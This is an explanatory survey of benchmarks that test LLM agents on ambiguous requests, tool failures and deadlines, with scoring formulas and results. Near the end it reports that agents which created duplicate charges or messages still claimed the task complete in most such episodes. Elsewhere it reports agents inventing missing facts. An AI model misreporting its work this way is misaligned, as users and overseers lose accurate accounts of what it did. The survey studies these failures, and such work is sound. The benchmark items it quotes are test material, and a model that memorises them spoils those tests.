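# Ambiguous requests, tool failures and deadlines in combination: testing LLM agents across connected services, and the limits of simulated environments

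## Agents that work across connected services, and how they are tested

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that pursues a task by calling software tools over several steps and reading what they return. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent can send the e-mail, move the meeting or pay for the ticket itself. Many current agents work across connected services, which are applications that share data, accounts, people or infrastructure, so an action or failure in one can affect another. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026) describes an agent that works in Google's Gmail, Docs, Drive and Sheets, as well as in Slack and Microsoft 365, which belong to other companies. In *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, the journalist Shivam gives the example of an agent that prepares a business trip from a single instruction. It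 checks the flight confirmations in the mailbox, looks for gaps in the calendar, researches transport and draws up a schedule.

An agent that works across connected services can face three problems, often within one task. The user's request may be ambiguous, meaning that it has more than one reasonable reading and the readings call for different actions. A tool may fail by returning an error, nothing at all, or a wrong or incomplete result that looks normal. There may also be a deadline, after which a correct action no longer counts as success. Most tests of how agents handle these problems introduce one kind at a time. They also tend to run in a simulated environment, which is software that imitates the applications, and often the user as well, so the agent never touches a live service.

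### Tool calls, reading and writing

A tool is a function that a program offers to the model, such as searching a calendar or reserving a room. To use it, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text with the function's name and a value for each of its arguments. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides tool use into several decisions: whether the task needs a tool, which tool fits, which parameters it takes and what values to give them. A correctly formatted call can still contain a wrong value, such as the identifier of the wrong meeting.

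Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, describe how a run unfolds. The agent starts with a system prompt that lists the tools, their arguments and what they return, and sometimes rules it must obey. It then receives a task. At each step it may reason and call a tool, and the environment responds, until the agent decides to stop. Their example is the request "Change my flight tomorrow to the cheapest option". The agent has to fetch the user's profile, list the user's reservations, find the cheapest alternative flight and modify the reservation. It needs the profile to look up the reservations, and it needs both the right reservation and the right flight to make the change. An early mistake therefore spoils every step that depends on it, even if each later call is correct in itself.

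Only the last of those steps is a write, meaning that it changes the airline's records; the others just read them. An agent can usually repeat a read without harm, but a repeated write may send a second message or charge a card twice. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets toolmakers add four optional labels. These indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes destroy something or only add to it, whether it is safe to repeat a call with the same arguments, and whether the tool interacts with an open-ended set of external parties. A tool with no labels counts as the risky case on all four. The labels are hints that nothing enforces, so a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files. Many servers supply no labels.

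### The parts of a test

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines a test task as four components, (*d*, *S*₀, *T*, *v*), where *d* describes what the agent should do, *S*₀ is the initial state of the applications, *T* is the set of tools, and *v* is the verifier, a function that compares the initial and final states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In a flight-booking task, for example, the verifier checks that the reservation has the status "confirmed" and carries the right passenger's name. The agent's own claims do not affect the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise defines the outcome of a flight booking as whether a reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent says it has booked the flight.

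Many tests add a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person making the request. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of such tests, with customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. The simulated customer has a private instruction that gives it an identity, a request and some preferences. The agent has to learn these through conversation, and the customer cannot see the agent's tool calls. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her the most money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent may look up as much information as it likes. It passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card, and if its messages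 contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

This kind of check is fast and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment, but it can wrongly pass or fail an agent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's policy by issuing the return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass. Anthropic reports that in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the user better than the expected solution, but failed the task as written.

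Comparing final states also requires each task to have exactly one correct final state. If an instruction did not name a payment method, the simulated customer might pick a different card on each run, which would change the correct final database. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task repeatedly and rewrote the instruction until they were certain it was unambiguous. This is sound practice for measuring most skills, but it leaves ordinary test tasks without ambiguity, so anyone who wants to study ambiguity has to put it back and then decide what the right behaviour is.

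A verifier can also check each write action instead of only the final state, so it can judge whether the agent acted in time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated smartphone.

### Counting successes

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The simplest measure of success is pass@1, the share of tasks the agent solves in a single attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. It differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which rises with *k* while pass^k falls.

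Take an agent with a success rate of 75% per run, the example that Anthropic uses. The chance that three runs all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. That calculation assumes the same 75% on every task. Suppose instead that the agent always solves half of the tasks and solves the other half every second time. Its pass@1 is still 75%, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.125)/2, about 56%. Testers therefore have to estimate pass^k task by task. If *c* out of *n* runs of a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is

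C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The fraction is the share of all such choices in which every run was a success.

The strict measure is usually more informative for an agent that writes to live applications, because its failed attempts can have immediate effects. A programmer can discard two failed drafts and keep the third, but a message to the wrong team has already been sent.

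### Perturbations, one at a time and together

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a test task, such as a missing detail or an injected error, that a tester makes to see whether the agent still succeeds. Robustness is the degree to which success holds up under such changes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate it from consistency, which concerns repeated runs under identical conditions and is what pass^k captures. They measure robustness as a ratio with a ceiling of 1:

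*R* = min(accuracy with the perturbation / accuracy without it, 1).

An isolated test applies one perturbation at a time and keeps everything else at its normal setting. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. It perturbs one of four sources of information that an agent relies on: the user's message, the written procedures for the task, the context from earlier interaction, and the tool descriptions. Each perturbation removes something the agent needs, adds something irrelevant, or replaces something true with something false, which gives twelve families of perturbation. A separate language model then checks that the edit changes exactly one source, that the goal is the same as before, and that the task still has a solution. When the edit removes necessary information, the agent has to ask for it, and the simulated user then supplies it.

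Each perturbed task forms a pair with its unaltered original, and both run with the same supporting software and grader. Xu and colleagues conclude that any difference in results within a pair comes from the perturbation. Because runs also vary by chance, this conclusion is more reliable for averages over many pairs than for any single pair.

Average scores under perturbation can reveal differences between models that score the same on unaltered tasks. On a set of professional tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 without perturbations. With perturbations, Hunyuan-3-High fell to 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max to 36.4, or about 0.85 and 0.57 of their original scores.

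Other work also tests one kind of problem at a time, with different categories. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) has four families of perturbation and uses only one in each test. They alter the tools' interface, the wording of the user's request, the content that tools return, or the conditions during execution. Rabanser and colleagues compute their ratio separately for tool faults, for changes in the environment such as reordered data fields, and for reworded instructions, and then average the three. The average therefore includes no run that combines a reworded instruction with a failing tool.

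A combined test applies two or more perturbations in the same run. Gupta crosses three levels of rewording with two levels of injected tool faults on twenty tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, so some runs combine a reworded request with unreliable tools. Gupta combines them because testing each dimension in isolation "provides an incomplete picture". An assistant with access to someone's calendar and chat would face ambiguous requests, tool failures and deadlines, but this test covers only tool failures, since the rewordings are meant to preserve what the request asks for and deadlines are not varied.

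### Two questions about test results

An agent that handles an ambiguous request, a failing tool and a deadline in separate tests may still fail when all three occur together. An agent that succeeds in a simulated environment may also fail in the live services that the environment imitates. Testing for one of these problems does not rule out the other, since a test can combine all three difficulties but run on a simulated calendar, and a trial in real applications may happen to include none of them.

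Researchers often call the second problem the "sim2real" gap, the difference between results in simulation and in reality. Part of the gap comes from the simulated applications. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025) criticises existing test environments because "simulated pages never fail to load" and events do not arise spontaneously. Another part comes from the simulated users. The subtitle of *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls them "unreliable proxies" for human users, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares how simulated and human users behave on τ-bench, a benchmark of 165 tasks.

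### A running example

An invented case makes both questions concrete. At 11:50 a user writes to an agent: "Tell the team that Thursday's review has moved to 3 pm, and book a room, by noon."

The agent has tools for four applications. The calendar holds the user's meetings, with their times and invitees. The contacts application links each colleague to a team and to a chat account. The agent can read earlier conversations and send messages in the chat application. The room-booking service has one tool to list free rooms and another to reserve one.

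The calendar shows two reviews on Thursday, with different teams, and neither is at 3 pm yet. When the agent tries to reserve a room, the call times out, meaning no answer arrives within the time the software allows.

Success depends on what the applications contain at noon. Everyone on the team whose review has moved must have received one message with the new time, and the other team must have received none. The booking service must show exactly one reservation for that review, on Thursday at 3 pm. Nothing else may have changed, including the calendar, which the user did not ask the agent to edit. The agent can read any data and ask the user questions without losing credit, because the verifier checks only the agent's writes, and when they took effect, against these conditions.

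## Ambiguous requests, tool failures and deadlines as separate demands

In the running example, the agent has ten minutes to deal with an ambiguous request, a failing tool and a deadline. To measure how it handles one of these, a tester needs to define that problem exactly, because each resembles other problems that call for different behaviour. For instance, the agent should ask the user which of the two reviews has moved, but not what to do about a server that is busy for five seconds.

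### Ambiguous requests

A request's wording and the data in the applications together determine whether it has several readings that call for different actions. For example, "Thursday's review" is ambiguous only if the calendar shows more than one review that day, which an agent may not know until it checks.

Paraphrasing a request, as in Gupta's test, adds no ambiguity. For example, "Let the team know that Thursday's review is at 3 now" calls for the same message as the original request.

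Missing information is more similar to ambiguity. If the user had written that the review had moved without saying when, the agent would need to find the new time but would not have to choose between competing readings. AgentPerturb creates requests like this by deleting a necessary detail. An impossible request has one clear reading that the agent cannot carry out, for example because no room is free at 3 pm. Other requests are clear and feasible but need the user's approval first, such as a purchase whose price has gone up since the user asked for it.

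*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "underspecified" both when the agent can list the options, as with two shirts that the user might want to return, and when there are too many to list, as with dozens of possible flights. Using one term is reasonable for the paper's purpose, since the agent has to ask in either case, but the question it should ask differs. The agent can offer a choice between the two shirts, but it should ask an open question about the flights.

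The words "by noon" are a hard case for the definition because they might apply only to the room booking or to the message as well. They do not make the request ambiguous in the sense used here, since an agent that finishes both jobs by noon satisfies both readings. The same is true of "a room". Several rooms may be free, but the user expressed no preference, so any of them will do. An agent that treated every open detail as an ambiguity would ask unnecessary questions.

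An agent given an ambiguous request should first read the data in the applications. If yesterday's chat shows the user and one of the teams discussing a move to 3 pm, the agent can infer which review is meant. If the data fit both readings, it should ask, because it cannot take back a message that the wrong team has already read. Where a wrong guess is easy to correct, guessing may be better than interrupting the user. No single threshold for asking suits every user. Froger and colleagues, who built Gaia2, point out that users differ in how often and when they want to hear about ambiguities, so they had the writers of their test tasks state in each request that the agent should report them.

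### Testing whether agents ask

AppWorld-UL builds on AppWorld, a simulated environment with more than 475 functions across nine everyday applications, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. Chen and colleagues took tasks that an agent could solve alone and changed each one so that the solution depends on something only the user knows. They add the user's private knowledge, *K*, to the usual parts of a task, such as the instruction and the initial state. *K* is a set of question-and-answer pairs, which is empty in an ordinary task.

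Suppose the original instruction is to return the Nike shirt the user bought on January 15. To make it ambiguous, the testers change it to "return the shirt I bought last week", make sure the order history contains several shirts from that week, and move the deleted detail into *K*. To make a task impossible, they alter the applications so that the agent cannot follow the instruction, and *K* contains an alternative the user would accept. For an approval task, *K* contains the user's decision. Chen and colleagues made all these changes by hand and spent about six hours on each.

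The simulated user checks whether the agent's question matches a pair in *K*. If it does, the simulated user gives the answer in natural wording. Otherwise it replies with something like "Please decide it yourself". The scoring software can therefore track which of the necessary questions the agent has asked. To pass, the agent must ask all of them and leave the applications in the correct final state. Extra questions are not penalized, because Chen and colleagues did not want to punish reasonable ones, so the score does not measure how many needless questions an agent asks.

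Of the benchmark's 516 tasks, 306 contain one kind of problem, divided equally between underspecified, impossible and approval tasks, and the other 210 combine two or three kinds. The best agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and called the applications by writing short programs. It passed 48.6% of all tasks and 35.7% of the combined ones. Among the tasks with a single problem, it passed 50.0% of the underspecified ones, 61.8% of the impossible ones and 60.8% of those that required approval. Qwen 3.7 Max's results varied more, at 33.3%, 55.9% and 67.7% respectively.

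The low scores on underspecified tasks make sense. An impossible request usually produces a sign of trouble, such as an error or an empty search result, and an approval task includes a condition the agent can check. But when a request for a shirt is ambiguous, the agent may return the wrong one even though every call succeeds.

To measure how much of the difficulty comes from missing information, Chen and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5.5 the contents of *K* at the start. Its success rate rose from 41.8% to 78.1%, not far below the 85.3% it reached on the original AppWorld tasks. When the simulated user refused to answer anything, the success rate fell to 12.8%. The comparison slightly favors the informed agent, which no longer had to ask questions to pass, but the 36-point gap is too large for that to be the main reason. The agent failed mostly at obtaining and using the user's knowledge,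 rather than at operating the applications.

Some agents failed because they never noticed a problem and carried out the first plausible reading of the request. Others noticed it but invented the missing fact. Some asked questions too vague for the user to answer. Others received a good answer but then forgot another part of the task. In the running example, such an agent would learn which review had moved and tell the right team, but never book the room. Agents also sometimes asked several questions at once and mixed up the replies.

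The way an agent calls its tools also has a large effect on its score. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 27.3% overall when it made structured function calls instead of writing programs. A score on AppWorld-UL therefore reflects both the model and the software around it. The simulated user appears to be a smaller source of error. Chen and colleagues read 312 of its replies and judged four to be wrong, and the GPT-5.5 agent scored between 39.2% and 44.5% depending on which model simulated the user.

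### Tool failures

A tool fails when it does not do what it should with a valid call. In a loud failure, the agent receives a sign that something went wrong. Examples are a timeout and a rate limit, where a service refuses further calls because it has received too many in a short time. In a silent failure, the agent receives no such sign. The contacts application might return five of a team's eight members, or the booking service might return a list of free rooms that is ten minutes out of date. Both results have the expected format but the wrong content.

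When a tool's interface changes, the tool still works, but a call in the old form produces an error, so the change can look like a loud failure. If the developers have renamed an argument, for example, the old call will fail every time the agent repeats it. The agent has to read the tool's current description and change the call to match.

An error message does not prove that a tool has failed, and a tool can fail without returning one. In one of the impossible tasks in AppWorld-UL, the user asks the agent to forward a company announcement to an e-mail address that does not exist. The e-mail application correctly returns an error. Retrying or switching tools will not help, because only the user can supply the right address.

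How the agent should respond depends on how long the fault lasts and on whether the call reads or writes. It can repeat a read that has timed out, after a short wait if the service is busy. If the tool is permanently unavailable, it should look for another way to get the same result, or stop and tell the user if there is none. It should check a suspicious result against a second source before acting on it.

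A write that times out needs more care. When the room reservation in the running example times out, the service may still have made the reservation, and a second attempt could then book a second room. Before retrying, the agent should check the list of free rooms. If the room is no longer listed, the reservation probably went through, although a colleague may have taken the room in the meantime.

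### Testing recovery from tool failures

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark that separates these cases. It has 400 basic tasks and 270 simulated tools modelled on real services. Each task is a chain of calls in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. The simplest hundred tasks have only one route to the goal. The others offer alternatives, from a single interchangeable tool to several branches that each have more than one route.

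Every task has one version without a fault and four with a fault, which makes 2,000 versions in total. The faults are either loud or silent, which Zhu and colleagues call explicit and implicit, and either temporary or permanent. A temporary fault affects only the first call to a tool, and a permanent one affects every call. Temporary loud faults produce error messages such as "Gateway Timeout" or "Too Many Requests", and permanent ones produce messages such as "Tool Permanently Removed". Silent faults include a temperature of −50 °C in a city, weather data for Tokyo in answer to a question about Beijing, and a completed booking without a confirmation number.

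The software injects the fault at a planned point in the chain. Where the agent can choose between interchangeable tools, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent cannot avoid it by luck. An agent succeeds if it retries after a temporary fault and takes another route when the fault is permanent. If no other route exists, it succeeds by stopping and reporting the problem.

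Zhu and colleagues ran every model with each of two prompts. The standard one did not mention failures. The failure-aware one warned that tools might fail or return unexpected data, told the agent to check whether results made sense, and allowed it to stop if a step was impossible. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the success rate with the standard prompt, then with the failure-aware one.

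| Model | No fault (%) | Loud, temporary (%) | Loud, permanent (%) | Silent, temporary (%) | Silent, permanent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 → 71.3 | 34.8 → 46.8 | 12.0 → 25.5 | 9.8 → 19.8 |

When warned, these models cope with a brief, loud failure almost as well as with no failure at all. They do much worse when the data are wrong but come with no error message. Zhu and colleagues also measured the recovery rate, which is the share of runs with a fault in which the agent responded to the fault correctly, whether or not it finished the task. With the failure-aware prompt, the recovery rate across all models averaged 81% for temporary loud faults and was 54 points lower for temporary silent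 ones. The gap was smaller for permanent faults, about 21 points, mainly because agents recovered from only 38% of the loud ones.

A third measure, recovery cost, measures wasted effort. For a run that succeeds, it is 1 − *c*\*/*c*, where *c* is the number of calls the agent made from the first faulty result to the end and *c*\* is the fewest that would have been enough. An agent that made eight calls when four were enough scores 0.5, and a failed run scores 1. For permanent silent faults, the average was above 0.7.

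The standard prompt may itself cause some of the poor performance. It instructs the agent to complete every part of the task and skip nothing, but when a permanent fault blocks the only route, the correct response under the scoring rules is to stop. On such tasks with a loud fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview succeeded 9% of the time with the standard prompt and 60% with the failure-aware prompt, which explicitly permits stopping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 6% to 21%, so the lack of permission to stop does not fully explain the poor performance.

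Agents can still fail to recover from a fault after being told about it. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an experiment on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, using two DeepSeek V4 and two Qwen 3.7 models. In half of the runs, additional software attached a note to the faulty result that identified the fault and the tools that could help. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), this raised the success rate across the four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. That is a large improvement, but the agents still failed in more than 70% of the runs with the note.

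ToolMaze leaves out two important cases: stale data that looks plausible, and writes that take effect even though they time out. Zhu and colleagues required every silent fault to be detectable by common sense, without outside information. A ten-minute-old list of free rooms would not qualify, because nothing in it looks wrong. An agent that accepts a temperature of −50 °C is unlikely to do better with plausible stale data, so the scores for silent faults are probably optimistic. The benchmark also returns the error message instead of running the simulated tool, so a write that times out has never taken effect, and repeating it is always safe, with no risk of a double booking.

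The software that runs ToolMaze's agents also has a flaw. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the software executed only the first but kept the whole reply in the record, so on later steps the model could take the skipped calls to have run. This may have lowered the scores of models that tend to write several calls at once, even on tasks without faults, so comparisons between fault types are safer than comparisons between models.

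### Deadlines

A deadline limits clock time, but many tests limit steps or tokens instead, mainly to control costs. ToolMaze, for example, ends a run after 25 steps. Such a limit doesn't measure timeliness, because an agent could think for an hour before each step and still pass. An agent that waits nine minutes for a colleague's reply may use one step and hardly any tokens, but nearly all of the time between 11:50 and noon. Longer reasoning uses both tokens and time, but the time per token depends on the model and hardware.

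In the running example, a message that the agent sends at 11:59 is late if the chat service delivers it at 12:01, because success depends on when a write takes effect. The agent cannot speed up delivery, but it can send the message earlier to allow for the delay.

Some instructions also set an earliest time. A user might ask the agent to order a cab if a colleague has not replied after three minutes. Ordering after one minute is as wrong as ordering after ten. When an instruction ties an action to a time or an event, the agent should wait and keep checking whether the condition has been met. If no new information could change the right action, it should act at once.

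Many simulated environments cannot test any of this, because their clock effectively stops while the model thinks.

### Gaia2: a simulated phone with a running clock

The Gaia2 benchmark covers ambiguous requests, tool failures and deadlines in separate groups of tasks. Meta Superintelligence Labs first proposed it in *ARE* (2025), and Froger and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It runs on a software platform called Agents Research Environments (ARE).

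The environment imitates a smartphone with twelve applications, including e-mail, two messaging services, a calendar, contacts, shopping and cabs, which together offer 101 tools. Each of the ten versions of the phone has a different fictional user, contacts that match across the applications, and between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens of content. Human annotators wrote 800 tasks, 160 for each of five abilities: Execution, Search, Ambiguity, Adaptability and Time. Froger and colleagues then made two altered copies of a subset of 160 tasks. The Noise copy adds disturbances, and the Agent2Agent copy places other agents between the main agent and the applications. These 320 tasks bring the total to 1,120. There is no separate group for combined abilities, because early attempts to write one produced unnatural tasks.

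Time in the simulation passes while the model generates its response, so e-mails, replies and cancellations can arrive before it finishes. The software does this by pausing the clock during each response and then moving it forward by the time the response took to generate, which keeps outages and rate limits at the model's provider from distorting the results. If the agent waits, the simulation jumps to the next event, so testing a long wait takes little real time.

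The verifier compares the agent's writes with a minimal correct sequence that the annotators specified. The agent must have used the same write tools the same number of times. Values such as an e-mail's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges whether the text of a message is equivalent. An action that depends on another must come after it, and some actions must fall within a time window. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the verifier's verdicts matched the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were real successes. When a language model judged whole runs by itself, only 53% of the runs it accepted were real successes.

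The verifier can fail an agent for things that a user might not mind. An agent fails if it sends the right text through one messaging application when the correct sequence uses the other. It also fails if it puts an event in the wrong place and then corrects the mistake, although it would pass if the verifier compared only final states.

The table gives pass@1 for three models, averaged over three runs. It includes Execution for comparison, a category where the agent must carry out a series of writes without any special complication.

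| Model | Execution (%) | Ambiguity (%) | Time (%) | Noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 51.9 | 0.0 | 35.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 24.2 | 8.1 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 20.4 |

"High" refers to how much GPT-5 reasons before it answers. The Execution, Ambiguity and Time groups contain different tasks, so the difference between two columns does not measure the effect of adding ambiguity or a deadline.

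The Ambiguity tasks go beyond the definition above to include requests with missing information, such as a cab ride without a pickup point, and impossible ones, such as buying an item that is out of stock. In another example, the user wants a yoga session in the calendar at 6 pm on six consecutive days and adds, "Ask me in case there are conflicts." The agent should carry out the clear parts and then report the problem. The task ends before the user answers, so Gaia2 tests whether the agent notices a problem and holds back, but not whether it can use the answer. AppWorld-UL does test that. A score of 51.9% is weak, given that the request itself includes an instruction to report problems.

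In the Noise tasks, tools fail at random, their interfaces change, and irrelevant events such as unwanted e-mails arrive during the task. Froger and colleagues do not describe any silent failures. They also varied the noise level on the 160-task subset. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 31.2% of the tasks without noise, 35.0% at a low level, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at a high level. The small rise at the low level is probably chance. The model solved about a quarter fewer tasks at the default level than without noise, but because all the disturbances occurred together, the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from failing tools.

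### What the running clock changes

All of Gaia2's Time tasks can be solved within five minutes. Some require an action at a set time, such as sending a follow-up message in two minutes if someone has not replied. Others require an action in response to an event, such as buying running shoes as soon as they are available in size 6 for less than $100. The agent may have to act once or repeatedly, and misleading events occur along the way. When the verifier checks timing, it accepts an action from 5 seconds before to 25 seconds after the correct moment.

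GPT-5 (high) passed none of these tasks, although it had the best scores in the other columns of the table. To see whether slowness was the cause, Froger and colleagues repeated the test in an "instant" mode, in which generating a response takes no simulated time. GPT-5 (high) rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, overtaking Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 (high) was evidently better at working out what to do and when, but too slow to do it in time.

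Results for GPT-5 with less reasoning fit this explanation. Its Execution score was 31.9% with minimal reasoning, 52.7% with low and 69.2% with high, while its Time score fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero. A developer who chose the setting by its performance on tasks without deadlines would therefore pick high reasoning, which scored zero on Time. GPT-5 (high) still failed about two thirds of the Time tasks when its thinking took no time, so speed is not the only obstacle.

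Froger and colleagues also tested whether their software's limit of one tool call per step was lowering the agents' scores. Allowing several calls at once changed little. Claude 4 Sonnet's Time score rose from 8.1% to 9.5%, while GPT-5 with low reasoning fell from 2.3% to 1.0%.

These models all date from 2025. In mid-June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* listed sixteen models, all of which Meta itself had submitted in September 2025. The highest Time score was 8.5%, for Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking. Results for 2026 models on AppWorld-UL and ToolMaze show that ambiguous requests and silent tool failures remained difficult for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but neither benchmark has deadlines. The Time scores also become outdated fastest, because a model that reasons as well as GPT-5 (high) but responds much faster could approach the instant mode's 34.4% without understanding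 time any better.

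## How each demand makes the others harder

An agent has the same few minutes to resolve an ambiguity, recover from a failed call and meet a deadline, and it often relies on the same data and the same person for all three. The usual fix for one problem can therefore make another worse. An agent that waits for an answer has less time to repair a booking, and an agent that cannot read the chat history has more reason to ask for clarification.

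### Asking takes time

If the calendar and the chat history do not settle which review has moved, the agent has to decide whether a question is worth the wait. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a rule from decision theory to choices like this. The model estimates how likely each reading of the request is and how useful each action would be under that reading. It then predicts the possible answers to a question and estimates how useful its best action would be after each one. The value of a question *q* is

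VoI(*q*) = Σ p(*y*) · V(*b*, *y*) − V(*b*),

where V(*b*) is the expected usefulness of the best action given the agent's current beliefs *b*, V(*b*, *y*) is the same quantity after the answer *y*, and p(*y*) is the probability of that answer. The agent asks if the value exceeds a fixed cost *c*, which stands for the user's effort. Dong and colleagues tried the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses much the same comparison between asking and acting at once.

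With a deadline, the value of a question also depends on whether the answer can arrive in time. Suppose the chat history makes it 70% likely that one particular review has moved, and the agent scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. Guessing immediately has an expected score of 0.7. The agent could instead ask, wait as long as the deadline allows, and guess if no reply comes. If the reply arrives in time with probability *r*, the expected score is *r* + 0.7(1 − *r*), so asking adds 0.3*r*. If asking carries a penalty of 0.15, the agent should ask when *r* is above one half and guess when it is below. Anything else that uses up time, including a tool failure, lowers *r*.

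*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) handles delay differently, in a test where a model can answer a question from memory or look it up first. A correct answer earns the full reward if the model skips the lookup and a reduced reward if it doesn't. That suits a user who would like the answer soon but has no fixed deadline. With a deadline, the effect of a delay depends on when it happens. In the running example, a five-minute delay does no harm at 11:50 but makes success impossible at 11:55.

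A question can also come too late because of what the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this on 84 tasks from three existing benchmarks, each with a piece of information missing. They supplied the missing information themselves, without letting the agents ask, after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the task takes with complete instructions. This separates the value of the information from the agent's skill at noticing that it needs it.

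On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, agents had a pass@3 of 0.80 with complete instructions and 0.40 when they were not told the goal of the task. Supplying the goal after 10% of the actions raised the score to 0.78. Supplying it after 30% raised the score only to 0.50, and after 70% the score was 0.39, no better than without the goal. Timing mattered less when the instructions left out an input, such as the name of a data source. Agents scored 0.46 when they received the input after 10% of the actions, 0.36 after 50% and 0.25 after 90%, against 0.33 when they never received it.

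The groups are small, so the exact values are uncertain. The paper's summary also overstates the result in saying that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On a set of programming tasks with a missing rule, clarification 90% of the way through still gave a score of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with an upper bound. If *C*(*t*) is the share of actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing information, then

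value at *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*)),

because the agent cannot undo those actions. An agent that repairs a broken tool before asking its question may therefore lose twice. The answer arrives later, and more of the work may already rest on a guess.

In 300 further sessions, three models could ask for clarification whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal was missing from the request, the two models that asked did so too late for the answer to help much.

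### A failed lookup removes evidence

An agent can use data in the applications to resolve an ambiguous request only if the tools return that data. If the chat search times out, the agent has to search again or ask the user, and both take time. A silent failure can be worse. If the calendar returns only one of Thursday's two reviews and no error, the request looks clear, so the agent has no reason to ask and may announce the wrong meeting.

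An empty search result and a failed search also mean different things. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can look for a missing detail in old records or ask a person. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the detail, and α the probability that a single search finds it if they do. After *k* empty searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

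*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this falls from 30% before the first search to 21% after one empty result and 14% after two, so each empty result is a reason for the agent to stop searching and ask the user.

A search that ends in an error leaves the chance that the records contain the detail at 60%, so repeating the search may be better than asking. If the search tool returns an empty list when it has actually failed, the agent cannot distinguish the failure from a search that found nothing. It may then ask a question whose answer was already in the chat, and wait five minutes for a reply. Wang and colleagues' model leaves this problem out because it assumes that searches work as intended.

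### A write that times out

After the room reservation times out, checking the list of free rooms may not settle whether it went through. If the room is still listed, the service may never have carried out the request, may still be working on it, or may have made the reservation without updating the list. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests how agents handle this uncertainty in four simulated software tasks, such as publishing a release. If the request never ran, an ordinary retry completes the task and doing nothing leaves it undone. In the other two cases, an ordinary retry creates a duplicate. *RetryBench* therefore scores whether the evidence justified a retry separately from whether the retry happened to work.

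In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents create duplicates in six simulated services, including mail, billing and social media. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models and twelve kinds of fault. The grader reads a record of everything the services executed, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

The duplicate rate depends heavily on whether the original request has taken effect when the agent checks. When the service had completed the write and only its reply was lost, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked and saw that the write had gone through. When the original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they created a duplicate in 56% of episodes, because they checked too early, found nothing and tried again. Across the main experiment, the agent reported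 the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so its user would have had no reason to check.

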